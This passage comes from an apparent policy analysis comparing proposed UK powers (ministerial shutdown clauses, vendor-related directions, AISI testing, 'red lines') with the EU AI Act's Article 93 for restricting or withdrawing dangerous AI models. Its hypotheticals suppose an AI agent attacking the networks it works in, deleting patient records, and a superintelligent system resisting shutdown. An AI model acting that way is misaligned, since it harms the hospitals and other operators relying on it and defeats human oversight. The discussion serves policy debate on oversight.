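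The minister could then give a direction if an organisation's use of another company's goods or services creates, or could create, a risk to national security. The direction would have to be necessary and proportionate. It could ban or restrict the use of a product, or require the organisation to remove, disable or modify it. The supplier could be anywhere in the world.

In the hosted example, a minister could tell power companies and hospitals to disconnect the model as soon as tests suggested that an agent built on it might attack the networks it worked in, without waiting for a network to be compromised. The minister could also leave the model in use for writing letters but forbid anyone to give it access to a control system. This design is better than either shutdown clause on timing and flexibility.

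But the direction goes to the organisation using the product. It would not stop the public from using the chatbot, or a criminal from using it to attack a hospital that had never been a customer.

A cloud company that resells the model is a harder case. If power companies or hospitals depend on its services, it could be among the specified organisations. It also arguably uses the developer's model in connection with its own systems. The national security risk need not relate to the essential activity, and a direction can require an organisation to act outside the UK. A minister could therefore argue that the cloud company must stop offering the model. If a court accepted this, Part 4 would allow something close to a withdrawal order against resellers, though the developer's own service would continue. A company that only rents machines to the developer would be harder to reach, because the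 developer would be its customer, not its supplier.

Clause 43 of the Bill gives ministers a separate power to issue directions when a compromise of an organisation's systems threatens national security. The government's amendments would extend it to suppliers of essential goods and services. If hospitals came to depend on a frontier model, ministers could perhaps specify its developer as such a supplier, then issue directions to it if, for instance, intruders took over its servers. But because the power concerns the systems the developer itself relies on, it does not naturally cover a case where those systems are working normally and a customer uses the model to attack someone else.

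In the downloadable example, ministers could probably tell essential organisations to stop running the model, since the goods may come from any supplier. A vendor-related direction must identify the supplier and the product. This is simple for the original release, but the supplier of an altered copy from an anonymous account would be less clear.

These powers would involve more secrecy than the shutdown clauses. The minister could forbid an organisation from revealing that it had received a direction, and could leave sensitive information out of the published notice. Parliament would get annual figures on how many directions ministers had given, but no debate within days. The Lords Constitution Committee wanted organisations to have a right of appeal against penalties, and Clement-Jones tabled an amendment that would let a tribunal reconsider them in full. According to Mondaq, Lord Holmes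 warned that a related referral scheme could force companies to get Cabinet Office clearance before signing technology contracts.

### The October clause and the state of the Bill

The AI clause the government tabled on 19 October is meant to help it understand how AI security incidents occur and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper. Even on Smith's broad reading of the clause, ministers could punish a developer for refusing a test but could not order it to withdraw a model. A developer that cooperated could presumably keep selling the model.

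Incident reports could still help a minister considering a vendor-related direction, who would need to know what a model had done and under what conditions. At present, the developer may be the only one with the logs. A related amendment before the Commons in June would have given AISI technical details of incidents materially involving machine learning within 72 hours. Better reporting would help most with incidents like the hypothetical deletion of patient records, which hospital staff might otherwise treat as an ordinary software fault.

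The Bill had not become law by the start of December 2026, and ministers cannot use any of the new Part 4 powers until it does. They would then still need to make regulations before giving anyone a vendor-related direction.

### Who should decide

The people who want stronger powers disagree about who should hold them. Both shutdown clauses give the decision to a minister, who can act quickly and answers to Parliament but may worry about relations with Washington or losing investment. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a regulator that can intervene after a model's release. A regulator could build expertise and apply the same test to each developer, though Ofcom's slow investigation of X shows that having one doesn't guarantee a quick decision.

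AISI already has the expertise, and Clement-Jones proposed giving it inspection and enforcement powers. Lord Tarassenko, according to Mondaq, wanted to put its powers in statute. One of his amendments, in a later list published by UK Parliament, would make companies that provide certain digital services follow AISI's guidance when they rely on AI products. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former prime minister, believes AISI should not be a regulator. The practical case for this view is that developers now give AISI early access voluntarily, and they might share less with a body that could use the results to ban their models. But voluntary access also leaves AISI dependent on the companies it tests.

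Parliament could have AISI test the model and report its findings, and let a minister or regulator decide whether to restrict it. Developers would still have reason to be guarded, because a bad result might lead to an order. A legal duty to provide access would deal with that more directly.

Kidron's "red lines" clause would bar certain AI services from the UK until AISI had assessed and approved them. The developer would have to demonstrate that its service could not do any of several things, such as evade human oversight or substantially accelerate sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. Tests cannot prove that a model will never do something, so a ban that required certainty would keep out every capable general-purpose model. The clause also makes no provision for abilities that testers discover after AISI has given its approval.

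It was unclear whether her clause would cover such models. It applied only to "relevant digital services", and Kidron had tabled another amendment to find out whether that term included generative AI.

Beyond an emergency switch, ControlAI wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, and Fadilpašić reports that Sobel planned a bill to halt its development. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would deal with the danger before deployment, which makes sense if a superintelligent system might resist being turned off. The bill would help less in the two examples, where the models are dangerous but well short of superintelligent and already in use.

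Parliamentary committees have focused more on general regulation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November report listed the lack of a power to halt deployment among the gaps in UK law. On 30 November the Prime Minister called for humans to be able to intervene, less than three months after his government rejected one means of doing so.

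### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The European Union already has a power similar to the one the committees want. Article 93 of its 2024 AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026.

The Commission can begin by demanding documents from the provider. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a possible systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the Commission an alert. Systemic risk covers serious foreseeable effects on public health, safety or security across the EU, so a model's dangerous ability can count as a systemic risk even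 if no attack has occurred.

Before requesting any measures, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment legally binding and close the matter. Otherwise, the Commission can request that the provider comply with its duties under the Act, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request that the provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". For a restriction or withdrawal, Article 93 requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate".

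Although the Act uses the word "request", a provider that fails to comply with a measure can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is a much greater deterrent than the £20,000 maximum under Britain's consumer product rules. The binding promises could also have provided a clearer way to restore Fable 5 than private talks with the US Commerce Department.

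| | Sobel's clause | Clement-Jones's clause | Vendor-related direction | Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the order | Data centre operators | Data centre operators and AI providers, including those abroad | Specified essential organisations and their suppliers | The model's provider |
| What the order can require | Shutdown | Shutdown | A ban, restriction, removal or modification | Compliance, risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
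| Use before any attack | Probably not | Probably not | Yes, if use of the model could threaten national security | Yes, if necessary and appropriate |
| Effect on copies already downloaded | Could reach some that British data centres run as public services | Could also reach private copies by closing the data centre | Could stop essential organisations from using them | Cannot retrieve copies from people who refuse to delete them |

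Article 93 has weaknesses as an emergency power. It sets no deadlines for the evaluation or the dialogue, and a cautious Commission might spend months on both. Four months is also too short to judge how the Commission will use the power, or whether an American or Chinese developer would withdraw a model because of it. A developer could challenge a fine in court while continuing to supply the model.

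If the EU ordered a developer to withdraw a model, that would not automatically protect people in Britain. The developer might remove the model everywhere, or it could block only EU users and leave the British service running. Unlike a medical device manufacturer, the developer would have no duty to tell the British government, so ministers might first hear of the EU's decision from the news.
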